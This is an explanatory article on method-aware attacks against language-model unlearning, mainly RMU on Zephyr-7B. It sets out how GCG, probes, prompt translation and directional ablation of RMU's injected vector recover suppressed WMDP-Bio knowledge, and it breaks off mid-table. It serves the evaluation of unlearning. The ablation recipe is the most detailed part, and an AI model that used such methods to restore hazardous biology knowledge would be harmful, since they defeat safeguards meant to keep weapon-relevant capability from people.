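# Attacks designed for specific language model unlearning methods

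## How unlearning methods suppress knowledge, and what makes an attack method-aware

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen some of its training data. For a large language model, that data might be someone's private details, a copyrighted novel, or research papers that could help a person build a weapon. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would work, but few developers would pay to do it more than once. Researchers have therefore devised cheaper procedures, called unlearning methods, which adjust the finished model until it no longer shows the chosen knowledge.

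An unlearned model may still have knowledge that it no longer shows. Researchers test for this by attacking the model and checking whether the knowledge returns. Many of these attacks are applied the same way to every model, but others target the specific change that one unlearning method makes, so understanding them requires some knowledge of that method.

### Forgetting and hiding

An unlearning method usually needs two collections of text: a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains material on which the model's behavior should not change. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) say that the unlearned model should ideally match a model trained on the retain set alone. Researchers can train that second model for comparison when the material is invented. The TOFU benchmark, for instance, consists of question-and-answer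 biographies of 200 fictitious authors, so researchers can train one model on all of them and another on all but a few. The same comparison is much harder to run for hazardous biology, where the forget set is only a sample of a much wider body of knowledge.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to a running sum called the residual stream, which is the input to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. The model computes new activations for each prompt, but its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, change only with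 further training.

A model's knowledge of virology is stored in its weights, but it can only affect an answer through the activations. An unlearning method can therefore block the knowledge in the activations without changing the weights that store it, and the model's answers will look the same as if the knowledge had been removed.

Researchers disagree about whether a given method aims to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by intention. They class gradient ascent and its variants as aiming at removal, and methods that redirect activations or train refusals as aiming only at suppression. But the developers of the best-known redirection method presented it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues also point to findings that many methods meant for removal may act like suppression in practice, so a method's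 intended category is weak evidence of its actual effect. For safety purposes, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, propose a stricter test. They count unlearning as a failure if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that have little or nothing to do with the target knowledge.

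Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the behavior its developers want. The losses of the four methods below measure activations or output probabilities. None measures what knowledge remains in the weights, so a model can reach a very low loss with that knowledge intact.

### RMU: one vector for every forbidden topic

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still ranks among the most widely used unlearning methods. It works on the activations at one chosen layer. Its loss has two parts:

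$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts $x$ from the given set, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens $t$ in $x$. The activation $h_\theta(t)$ is computed for token $t$ at the chosen layer of the model being trained, which has weights $\theta$, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original model, before unlearning. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ denotes squared distance. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and a random direction, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts.

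So the first part drags every forget-set token toward the single point $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The second part holds retain-set tokens where they were.

For Zephyr-7B, an open model used in much of the later work, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. The forget set for biology came from scientific papers on PubMed and the retain set from Wikipedia text. They found it enough to update layer 7 and the two layers before it, and within those layers they changed only the feed-forward parts (the components that process each token separately). The layers after the seventh keep their original weights, but on a forbidden topic their input now consists largely of a vector they never received in training.

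An earlier version of the method steered activations toward what a novice would know about the subject. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction worked equally well, because the benefit came from making the activations longer, which left later layers unable to process them. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) analyzed this effect mathematically. They assumed that successful unlearning turns every forget-set activation into $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus a small error, and argued that the output then becomes partly random and the model's confidence in its next token falls. In practice, an RMU model tends to produce gibberish when it meets a forbidden topic. Dang and colleagues also found that the forget part of the loss fails to converge where activations are already longer than $c$, as they tend to be in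 middle and late layers, so RMU is better suited to early layers.

In an early layer, this loss should give activations on forbidden topics the same large component along $\mathbf{u}$, which activations on other topics should lack. Papers often call this injected vector "noise", which is misleading because RMU draws $\mathbf{u}$ once, before training, and never changes it. An attacker can therefore estimate the vector by averaging activations over many prompts, whereas noise that varied around zero from one prompt to the next would mostly cancel. Researchers have since removed the injected vector.

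### Gradient ascent and NPO: pushing answers down

The other methods in this group train on the model's output without directly targeting its activations. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between NPO, which works in "output space", and RMU, which works in the hidden representations.

Gradient ascent is the older and simpler idea. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to its training text, and gradient ascent runs the process backward on the forget set:

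$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer that the model should forget, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to $y$ given $x$. For running text, $x$ is the passage so far and $y$ is what follows. Lowering the loss lowers this probability.

The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound. As the probability of the answer approaches zero, its logarithm approaches minus infinity, so training can keep lowering the loss forever. Zhang and colleagues show, for a simple classifier, that the update from an example doesn't shrink even after the model has almost stopped predicting the answer. They call the outcome catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to forget 1% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, the quality of forgetting peaked at the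 sixth training step and then fell drastically.

Their remedy is negative preference optimization, or NPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The new symbols are $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the probability under the original model, and $\beta$, a positive number that controls how soon the push weakens. The fraction compares the answer's present probability with its old one. As the present probability approaches zero, so does the loss, which cannot go below zero.

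The difference from gradient ascent comes out most clearly in the gradient, the direction and size of each training update. For any single example the NPO gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W = 1$, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, for example, $W$ drops to about 0.18 once the answer has fallen to a tenth of its old probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth, so training makes much smaller updates on answers it has already suppressed. With $\beta$ close to zero, $W$ stays near 1 for much longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent.

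Developers seldom use either loss alone. They add a term that rewards the model for predicting the retain set, and NPO did best on TOFU with this term.

Gradient ascent and NPO should both make the forgotten answers less probable than in the original model. Neither loss specifies what the model should produce instead. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained by gradient ascent often produce repeated words or gibberish, while models trained by NPO with a retain term produce fluent sentences in the right format but with the wrong facts. Neither loss targets a specific layer either, so training may spread the change over much of the network, and an attacker can't look for a single vector introduced by the loss itself.

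### DPO: pushing refusals up

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a standard way of training a model to prefer some responses over others. It was not designed for unlearning. It matters here as a comparison, because researchers can use it to train refusals on exactly the forget-set topics and then ask whether real unlearning methods withstand attack any better. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, the loss is

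$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response (it "wins"), $y_l$ is the rejected one (it "loses"), the average runs over prompts with such a pair of responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As before, $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

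*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the usual setup for unlearning, in which refusals such as "I Don't Know" are the preferred responses and forget-set answers are the rejected ones. Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from the forget-set papers, then paired each question with one of 80 refusals as the preferred response and the correct answer as the rejected one. For retain-set questions, they made the correct answer the preferred response and a refusal the rejected one, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

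This loss should leave the model with higher refusal probabilities on forbidden topics. It should also leave some answer probabilities lower, since pushing the rejected answer down reduces the loss just as pulling the refusal up does. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by removing the preferred response from DPO. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) correctly describes NPO both this way and as a stabilized form of gradient ascent. DPO also has different side effects, and in the TOFU experiments models trained with it often claimed ignorance of everyday facts that were not targeted for unlearning.

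### Keeping score

Most researchers compare attacks on these methods using scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts, including 1,273 in the biology part, WMDP-Bio. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would be a hazard. A model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge a would-be attacker needs. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since a model may know the facts but be unable to put them together.

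MMLU, an older test that covers 57 subjects from law to physics, is the check on collateral damage. It is needed because a model that had forgotten everything would also count as a success on WMDP-Bio. But the overall MMLU score can hide damage to particular subjects. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, overall MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, while the virology score within it fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

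Questions on both tests have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. On a test as long as WMDP-Bio, a random guesser would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts.

Researchers usually score the answers by forced choice. They ignore what the model would have written and compare only the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, counting the most likely letter as its answer. Łucki and colleagues chose this method because it can detect knowledge behind a refusal. Even if a model would have begun its reply with "I'm sorry", it still gives each letter a probability, and the correct letter may rank highest if the model has kept the knowledge.

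Before any attack, their versions of Zephyr-7B scored as follows (in percent):

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| After RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| After NPO | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| After DPO on refusals | 27.9 | 49.7 |

The refusal-trained model scores closest to chance, although its training was not designed to remove knowledge. Forced-choice testing evidently fails to reveal knowledge under some kinds of suppression. The model had also learned to reject the correct option, which may well affect how it ranks the answer letters. Whatever the reason, a score near 25% is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. RMU's real advantage in this table is its MMLU score.

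Studies begin from slightly different scores, even for the same model (Li and colleagues have the original Zephyr-7B at 63.7% on WMDP-Bio), and different methods leave different amounts to recover. A common scale helps:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{attacked score} - \text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score} - \text{unlearned score}}$$

Suppose an original model scores 65%, the unlearned model scores 30%, and an attack raises the score to 51%. The attack has recovered 21 of the 35 points lost, or 60% of the gap. An attack that does nothing recovers 0%, and one that restores the original score recovers 100%. The figure can slightly exceed 100%, by chance or because the attack taught the model something.

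The measure becomes unreliable when the gap is small. In Li and colleagues' results for RMU on Zephyr-7B, the gap is 32.5 points on WMDP-Bio but only 15.8 on WMDP-Cyber, where the original model scored 44.0%. An error of one point in the attacked score therefore shifts the result by about 3% in biology and 6% in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues emphasize their biology results for this reason.

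### One search, two objectives

A standard attack is one that the attacker applies unchanged to every method. One example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for strings of tokens that make a model misbehave when added to a prompt. GCG uses gradients to choose token substitutions, and its usual objective is to make the model likely to begin its reply with a particular phrase, such as the opening words of a helpful answer. This objective suits a model that has learned to refuse, because the refusal is what keeps the attacker from the answer, and a reply that opens helpfully tends to continue helpfully. The objective does not depend on how the developers made the model safe. Li and colleagues ran GCG in this form against RMU and reported that RMU withstood it.

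Now suppose the attacker has read RMU's loss and knows that it pushes the activations at one early layer toward $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The attacker can keep the same search procedure and computing budget and change only the objective, searching for tokens that keep the activations at that layer close to those of the original model. This attack is method-aware, meaning that its objective, its location in the network, or the data it uses is chosen using knowledge of how the unlearning method works. Łucki and colleagues call such attacks adaptive, a term from earlier research on other machine-learning defenses.

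An attack is method-aware if the attacker would have had a reason to choose a different attack against another unlearning method. For example, there is an obvious reason to use an objective that holds layer-7 activations in place against RMU on Zephyr-7B, but hardly any reason to use it against NPO, whose loss has no layer-7 term. Targeting activations does not by itself make an attack method-aware, and neither does being powerful. Retraining an unlearned model on the whole forget set is a powerful attack, but the procedure is the same whichever method the developers used, and it supplies the knowledge it is supposed to uncover.

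How much of this an attacker can carry out depends on access, of which there are broadly four kinds:

- With access to prompts, the attacker can send text to the model and read its replies, and sometimes the probabilities behind them.
- With access to activations, the attacker can also read the vectors inside the model and change them while it runs.
- With access to the weights, the attacker holds a copy of the model and can prune it, retrain it or alter it in any other way.
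- With access to the original model, the attacker can run the same text through both versions and see exactly what unlearning changed.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for the most restricted of these situations, in which a company keeps its model on its own servers and customers see only outputs. Łucki and colleagues assumed everything on the list, and acknowledged that Li and colleagues had never claimed RMU could withstand so much. They argued that the choice was justified because unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from the weights, which outputs alone cannot confirm, and because capable models with public weights are increasingly common.

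Anyone who has the original model can ask it directly for the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, so an attack that relies on the original is better understood as a measurement of what the unlearned weights still hold. It becomes a practical threat when an attacker can manage without the original, for instance by making a substitute. Łucki and colleagues suggest making one by fine-tuning the unlearned model until its protections are gone.

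## Why standard attacks first rated RMU as robust

For much of 2024, published evidence suggested that attackers could not recover hazardous knowledge from models after RMU. Most of that evidence came from standard attacks, which had worked well against models trained to refuse.

### The tests in the WMDP paper

Li and colleagues took one question from WMDP-Bio and one from WMDP-Cyber and reworded each slightly so that the original Yi-34B, a larger open model than Zephyr-7B, refused to answer. They then ran GCG against both the original model and its RMU version to try to extract the correct answers. GCG succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an A100, a data-center graphics chip.

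The paper describes this experiment as qualitative, and two prompts are too few to support much more than that. An attack that works on 75% of prompts would still fail on both of two randomly chosen prompts about 6% of the time.

The other test used linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, in this case which of the four options is correct. It can find the correct answer in the activations even when the model doesn't output it. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. The probes scored only slightly above chance in both biology and cybersecurity, for both model sizes.

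Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a customer who sees only the model's outputs, though such a customer may also be able to fine-tune the model through the company's API (its interface for outside requests). Both tests gave the attacker more access than this, because GCG requires gradients and probing requires activations. The threat model excluded fine-tuning after unlearning, because the company can always apply unlearning just before it serves the model. In a comment below *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 research note, one of the WMDP authors confirmed that the WMDP paper had focused on this kind of customer and had examined only probing and GCG. The paper's claim was therefore narrower than "RMU removes knowledge", although Li and colleagues did present the two results as evidence that unlearned knowledge cannot be recovered.

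### Why GCG gets poor gradients from an RMU model

At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist token substitutions, because testing every token in the vocabulary at every position would take far too long. It represents the token at position $i$ as a vector $e_i$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $e_i$ has an entry for every possible replacement. The most negative entries mark the tokens that should lower the loss most, and GCG chooses its substitution from among them.

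In August 2024, Dang and colleagues argued that RMU spoils this estimate. Their argument starts from the assumption, introduced earlier, that successful unlearning turns the activation of every token $t$ in a forget-set text into the fixed vector plus a small error:

$$h_t = c\,\mathbf{u} + \varepsilon_t$$

A prompt can only influence the output through the activations at the chosen layer. The attacker's loss $J$ is therefore some function $G$ of those activations, where $G$ covers all the later layers and the comparison with the attacker's target phrase. By the chain rule,

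$$\nabla_{e_i} J = \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{h_t} G$$

The first factor measures how the activation changes when the token changes, and the second measures how the loss changes when the activation changes. Now substitute the assumption into the first factor. The vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is the same whatever the prompt contains, so its derivative is zero and only the error term remains:

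$$\nabla_{e_i} J = \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial \varepsilon_t}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{h_t} G$$

Dang and colleagues reason that as unlearning becomes more accurate, the error shrinks toward zero and so does the gradient. With almost no gradient to guide it, GCG picks poor substitutions.

The argument is plausible, but it has gaps. GCG uses the gradient only to rank candidate tokens, so a gradient that shrank evenly would leave the ranking unchanged. The search fails only if the remaining gradient is also uninformative, and that depends on treating the error as random. A small error also doesn't guarantee a small derivative, since a small quantity can still change quickly. Finally, the assumption that activations are close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$ seems too strong for the start of a prompt. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations for the first few words can't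 reflect a later mention of virology and need not be close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$.

Dang and colleagues found that activations on forget-set text aligned more closely with $\mathbf{u}$ as they raised $c$, and the alignment was nearly perfect at high values of $c$. But for the failure of GCG itself, they cite Li and colleagues' two-prompt experiment as implicit verification.

They interpret this as robustness, because RMU makes the attacker miscalculate. But the same derivation also describes an attack that has stopped working. A gradient is a local estimate. If nearly every prompt about viruses leads to the same activation, small changes to one such prompt will barely affect the loss, and the gradient will correctly be small. It gives no information about a very different string of tokens that would keep the injected vector from appearing at all. Such strings may exist, but GCG with its usual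 objective would have little to guide it toward them. The derivation also doesn't cover the weights of the later layers, where the knowledge may still be intact.

### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers had met this problem several years earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and usually finds the change by following gradients over many small steps. Some defenses seemed to stop these attacks, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many of them had only made the gradients useless, which is called gradient masking. They used "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable, for example because the defense includes an operation with no derivative, adds randomness, or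 runs a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

They listed five signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- Attacks that don't use gradients do better than attacks that do.
- An attack falls short of 100% success even with no limit on how much it may change the image.
- Random sampling finds successful changes that gradient-based attacks miss.
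- Allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the attacker limits set in the original papers. Classifier accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four defenses, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. The attacks still followed gradients, but Athalye and colleagues tailored each one to its target defense. Where a defense contained an operation with no usable derivative, for instance, they ran the operation as normal and substituted a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient.

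One of the two defenses without obfuscated gradients trained the classifier on adversarial images. Attacks on it sometimes succeeded, but not often enough to contradict its developers' claims, and accuracy under attack settled at 47%. When a defense really makes a model harder to attack, the search may well behave this way, making progress at first and then stalling.

RMU fits the first pattern better. If Dang and colleagues' derivation is right, uninformative gradients follow directly from the design of its loss. The five signs don't carry over exactly, since a GCG prompt has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. Still, a search that succeeds in under 50 steps on one model but has produced only gibberish after 2,500 on another looks stuck, and that should have prompted a check on the search itself. Łucki and colleagues confirmed this when they changed GCG's objective to suit RMU and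 raised the RMU model's WMDP-Bio score to 53.9%.

### Reading answers from intermediate layers

The gradient argument doesn't explain why linear probes failed, since they don't search for prompts. The logit lens, another technique that reads activations, also made RMU look robust. It converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer directly into next-token probabilities, a step the model normally performs only after the last layer. Unlike a probe, it needs no training.

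Łucki and colleagues applied the lens after every layer, compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and reported the best layer for each model:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, normal output (%) | WMDP-Bio, logit lens (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.4 | 66.2 | – |
| After RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 6% |
| After NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 26% |
| After DPO on refusals | 27.9 | 48.2 | 56% |

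The 31.8% for RMU is, if anything, too high, because picking the best of several dozen layers after seeing the scores raises the result somewhat by chance. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning methods remove knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does, and noted that this was consistent with Li and colleagues' probe results.

Even if RMU removes an answer from the residual stream, the weights could still hold everything needed to produce it. RMU acts at layer 7, while in the original Zephyr-7B the lens could read correct answers at layer 19. If the layers in between do much of the retrieval, the injected vector may stop them from producing the answer. A lens or probe would then find nothing in the early layers, because even the original model has not yet worked out the answer there, and nothing in the later layers, because the retrieval failed.

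Under the lens, RMU looked the most thorough of the three methods and refusal training the least. This order was badly misleading, because RMU's score recovered the furthest, to 64.7%, when Łucki and colleagues ablated directions in the same three models.

### Asking the question in other ways

An API customer can't use probes or GCG but can easily reword a question. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested changes to the prompt on RMU and on LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a term that keeps the model's behavior steady elsewhere. They tried few-shot prompting, placing five unrelated questions and their answers before the real question. They also rephrased questions as poems or conversations, replaced technical terms with common words, added filler text, and translated the questions into other languages.

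Doshi and Stickland's headline figure was an increase in accuracy of up to 1750%, from a version of Llama-3-8B trained with LLMU to unlearn cybersecurity. The model answered 1.0% of the original questions correctly and 17.8% after they were translated into Farsi, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores could fall below chance because they graded the model's written output and counted refusals and gibberish as wrong answers.

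For that reason they also reported accuracy on just the questions that the model answered. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions answered. For Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio, the best prompt against RMU was a translation into Hindi:

| Model and prompt | Correct, all questions (%) | Correct, answered questions (%) | Share answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 66.3 | 66.5 | nearly 100 |
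| RMU, plain question | 14.6 | 39.1 | 37 |
| RMU, question in Hindi | 29.3 | 32.1 | 91 |

Translation doubled the overall score because the model answered more often, but its accuracy on the questions it answered went down. If the RMU model had guessed at random on every question it failed to answer, it would have scored about 30% with no attack and between 31% and 32% with the Hindi translation. By this measure, translation added about one percentage point.

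Prompting recovered more knowledge from models unlearned with LLMU than from those unlearned with RMU. When WMDP-Bio questions were translated into Hindi, the LLMU version of Llama-3-8B answered about three quarters of them and got 48.6% of those right, more than guessing would produce. Doshi and Stickland concluded that both methods filter knowledge that is still in the model. For RMU, this conclusion rests much more on their fine-tuning results than on the prompts, since training on ordinary web text restored nearly the whole score.

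Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to eight methods and three model families in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They scored each model on its written answer and by forced choice, which largely removes the problem of unanswered questions. Only about 40% of the RMU model's written answers were a valid letter, close to the share implied by Doshi and Stickland's figures.

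When Jang and colleagues put irrelevant Hindi text before the question, the WMDP-Bio accuracy of a model unlearned with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) rose to 57.3%. The ELM model averaged around 30% across all the rephrased prompts, and the original model scored 66.5%, so adding the Hindi text recovered roughly three quarters of the gap. With that text added, linear probes also detected the knowledge in the ELM model.

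No other method showed a comparable rise. RMU's accuracy hardly changed under any of the prompts, and probes again found nothing in its activations. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), a method designed to withstand changes to the weights, also appeared robust. But the TAR model's score on a short version of MMLU had fallen, so part of its apparent robustness may be due to general damage.

Jang and colleagues described RMU and TAR as showing robust knowledge removal, months after Łucki and colleagues had restored RMU's full score by other means. Jang's attackers had no access to weights or activations, so the tests support the claim that RMU resists these particular prompts, but not the claim that the knowledge was removed. Hindi filler happened to disrupt whatever ELM had trained the model to do. RMU may have withstood the same text only because the filler left its topic detection intact.

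### How much a failed attack proves

Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one working method to show that a defense can fail, while a defender has to show that no method will work. A failed attack is therefore only partial evidence that the knowledge is gone, and how strong it is depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the knowledge was still there.

An attack's failure is weak evidence that an unlearning method removed knowledge if the attack also fails against most methods that only hide it. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a method removed the knowledge rather than hid it, and that the attack always fails when the knowledge is gone. If the attack would also fail against 90% of the methods that only hide knowledge, its failure raises the probability of removal from 50% to about 53%. If it would fail against only 10% of them, the probability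 rises to about 91%.

Testing an attack requires a control, a model that certainly has the knowledge and suppresses it in a similar way. Li and colleagues used the original Yi-34B as a control and showed that GCG worked on it. But that model was refusing, and GCG's usual objective is suited to overcoming refusals, so this was little evidence that GCG could get past a vector injected at an early layer. A better control would have been a model that was taught some harmless facts and then trained with RMU just long enough to hide them. There would be no guarantee that the facts were still in the model, but if an attack failed there too, its failure on the original RMU model would have deserved little weight.

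Even so, someone with an unmodified copy of GCG would have used seven hours of computing on one question and got nothing, and a customer who could only reword questions would have done little better than guessing. That resistance has some value for a company that keeps its weights private.

GCG with its usual objective, linear probes, the logit lens and reworded questions were all tested on a model that still injected RMU's vector whenever it detected a forbidden topic. That one mechanism could defeat all four, and none of them disabled it, so their failures are weaker evidence of robustness than four independent failures would be.

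## Removing the vector that RMU injects

Disabling RMU's mechanism took a few days' work. In July 2024 Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai published an informal research note on what RMU does inside Zephyr-7B. They ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the original model and the RMU model and compared the activations at each prompt's last token. From the output of layer 7 onward, the RMU model's activations pointed in a very different direction from the original model's and suddenly became much longer, and training with RMU's loss encourages both changes.

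Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU adds one large component to the residual stream when the topic is hazardous and does almost nothing otherwise. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes their account as two steps, in which the model detects a harmful prompt and then adds a large vector that overwrites the residual stream. "Overwrites" may be too strong, because if the vector is only added to the old contents, an attacker who subtracts it should recover them.

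### Ablating a single direction

Arditi had already shown, with other colleagues, that a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. He and Chughtai looked for a similar direction in the RMU model. They averaged the activations of the RMU model and the original model over a set of hazardous prompts, then subtracted one average from the other to get an estimate called a difference in means. They estimated one direction from biology prompts and another from cybersecurity prompts. They then ran the RMU model while removing the components along both directions from every intermediate activation, a technique called directional ablation.

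Ablating the vector that RMU injects made the model's output coherent again. When Arditi and Chughtai asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular antiviral drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model printed little more than the word "The" and a run of blank lines. After ablation, the RMU model answered in good English, but incorrectly, that no such mutation is known. Ablation recovered about 71% of the gap between the RMU model and the original on WMDP-Bio, and about 45% on WMDP-Cyber.

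Arditi and Chughtai took the incomplete recovery as a sign that RMU works at two levels. The injected vector was the shallow mechanism, which anyone could undo by removing the vector. Something deeper seemed to keep the rest of the knowledge inaccessible even after the vector was removed.

They guessed at the deeper mechanism. The feed-forward part of a layer consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in its input and writes a fixed vector into the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it responds. RMU's training code changes what the neurons write but not what they respond to. A neuron that responds to virology, and used to contribute something useful about it, may therefore now write the injected vector instead. Ablation can delete this new output without restoring the old one. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive, and a better attack soon left much less to explain.

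### One direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues released their study in September 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. They attacked the same RMU checkpoint of Zephyr-7B, which the WMDP team had made public, and had full access to both that checkpoint and the original model. They used the roughly 10,000 multiple-choice questions they had generated from the biology forget set as data for the attack, and used the WMDP-Bio questions only for testing.

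Their ablation differs from Arditi and Chughtai's mainly in using a separate direction for every layer. The attacker runs the questions through both models and records the activations after each layer $\ell$. The difference in means at that layer, over $N$ tokens $t$, is

$$\mathbf{d}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left(h^{\text{RMU}}_\ell(t) - h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(t)\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell = \frac{\mathbf{d}_\ell}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_\ell \rVert_2}$$

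where $h^{\text{RMU}}_\ell(t)$ and $h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(t)$ are the activations in the RMU model and the original model, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$ is the same difference rescaled to length 1. When the RMU model later answers a test question, the attacker intervenes after each layer and replaces the activation $h_\ell$ with

$$h_\ell - (h_\ell \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$$

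The dot product $h_\ell \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Multiplying it by $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$ gives the component to subtract.

For example, if activations had three numbers instead of the 4,096 in Zephyr-7B, the average activation at some layer might be (1, 1, 1) in the original model and (4, 1, 5) in the RMU model. The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If a token's activation in the RMU model is (5, 2, 5), its dot product with the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The attacker subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (4.2, 0, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, 2, −0.6).

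If the original model's activation for this token was (2, 2, 1), the attack has not restored it exactly, because ablation removed the 2 units that the original already had along the direction as well as the 5 that RMU added. A simpler attack would subtract the whole difference (3, 0, 4) from every token's activation. That would restore this token exactly, but it would damage any token that never received the vector, for example by changing (2, 2, 1) to (−1, 2, −3). Ablation removes only what each token has along the direction, so the attacker doesn't need to know where RMU has intervened.

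Ablation removes one dimension out of 4,096, which should be harmless if the model wasn't using it for anything important. *Beyond Forgetting* proves that a direction drawn uniformly at random is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the direction of any given concept. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound puts the chance of a cosine above 0.06 or below -0.06 at less than 0.2%. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) RMU draws its vector less uniformly than the proof assumes, so the MMLU score, which was 57.1% before ablation and 57.3% after, is better evidence that the removal is harmless.

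The hazardous knowledge came back completely, at least as WMDP-Bio measures it:

| What the attacker removes | WMDP-Bio (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 64.4 | – |
| Nothing (RMU model as published) | 29.9 | 0% |
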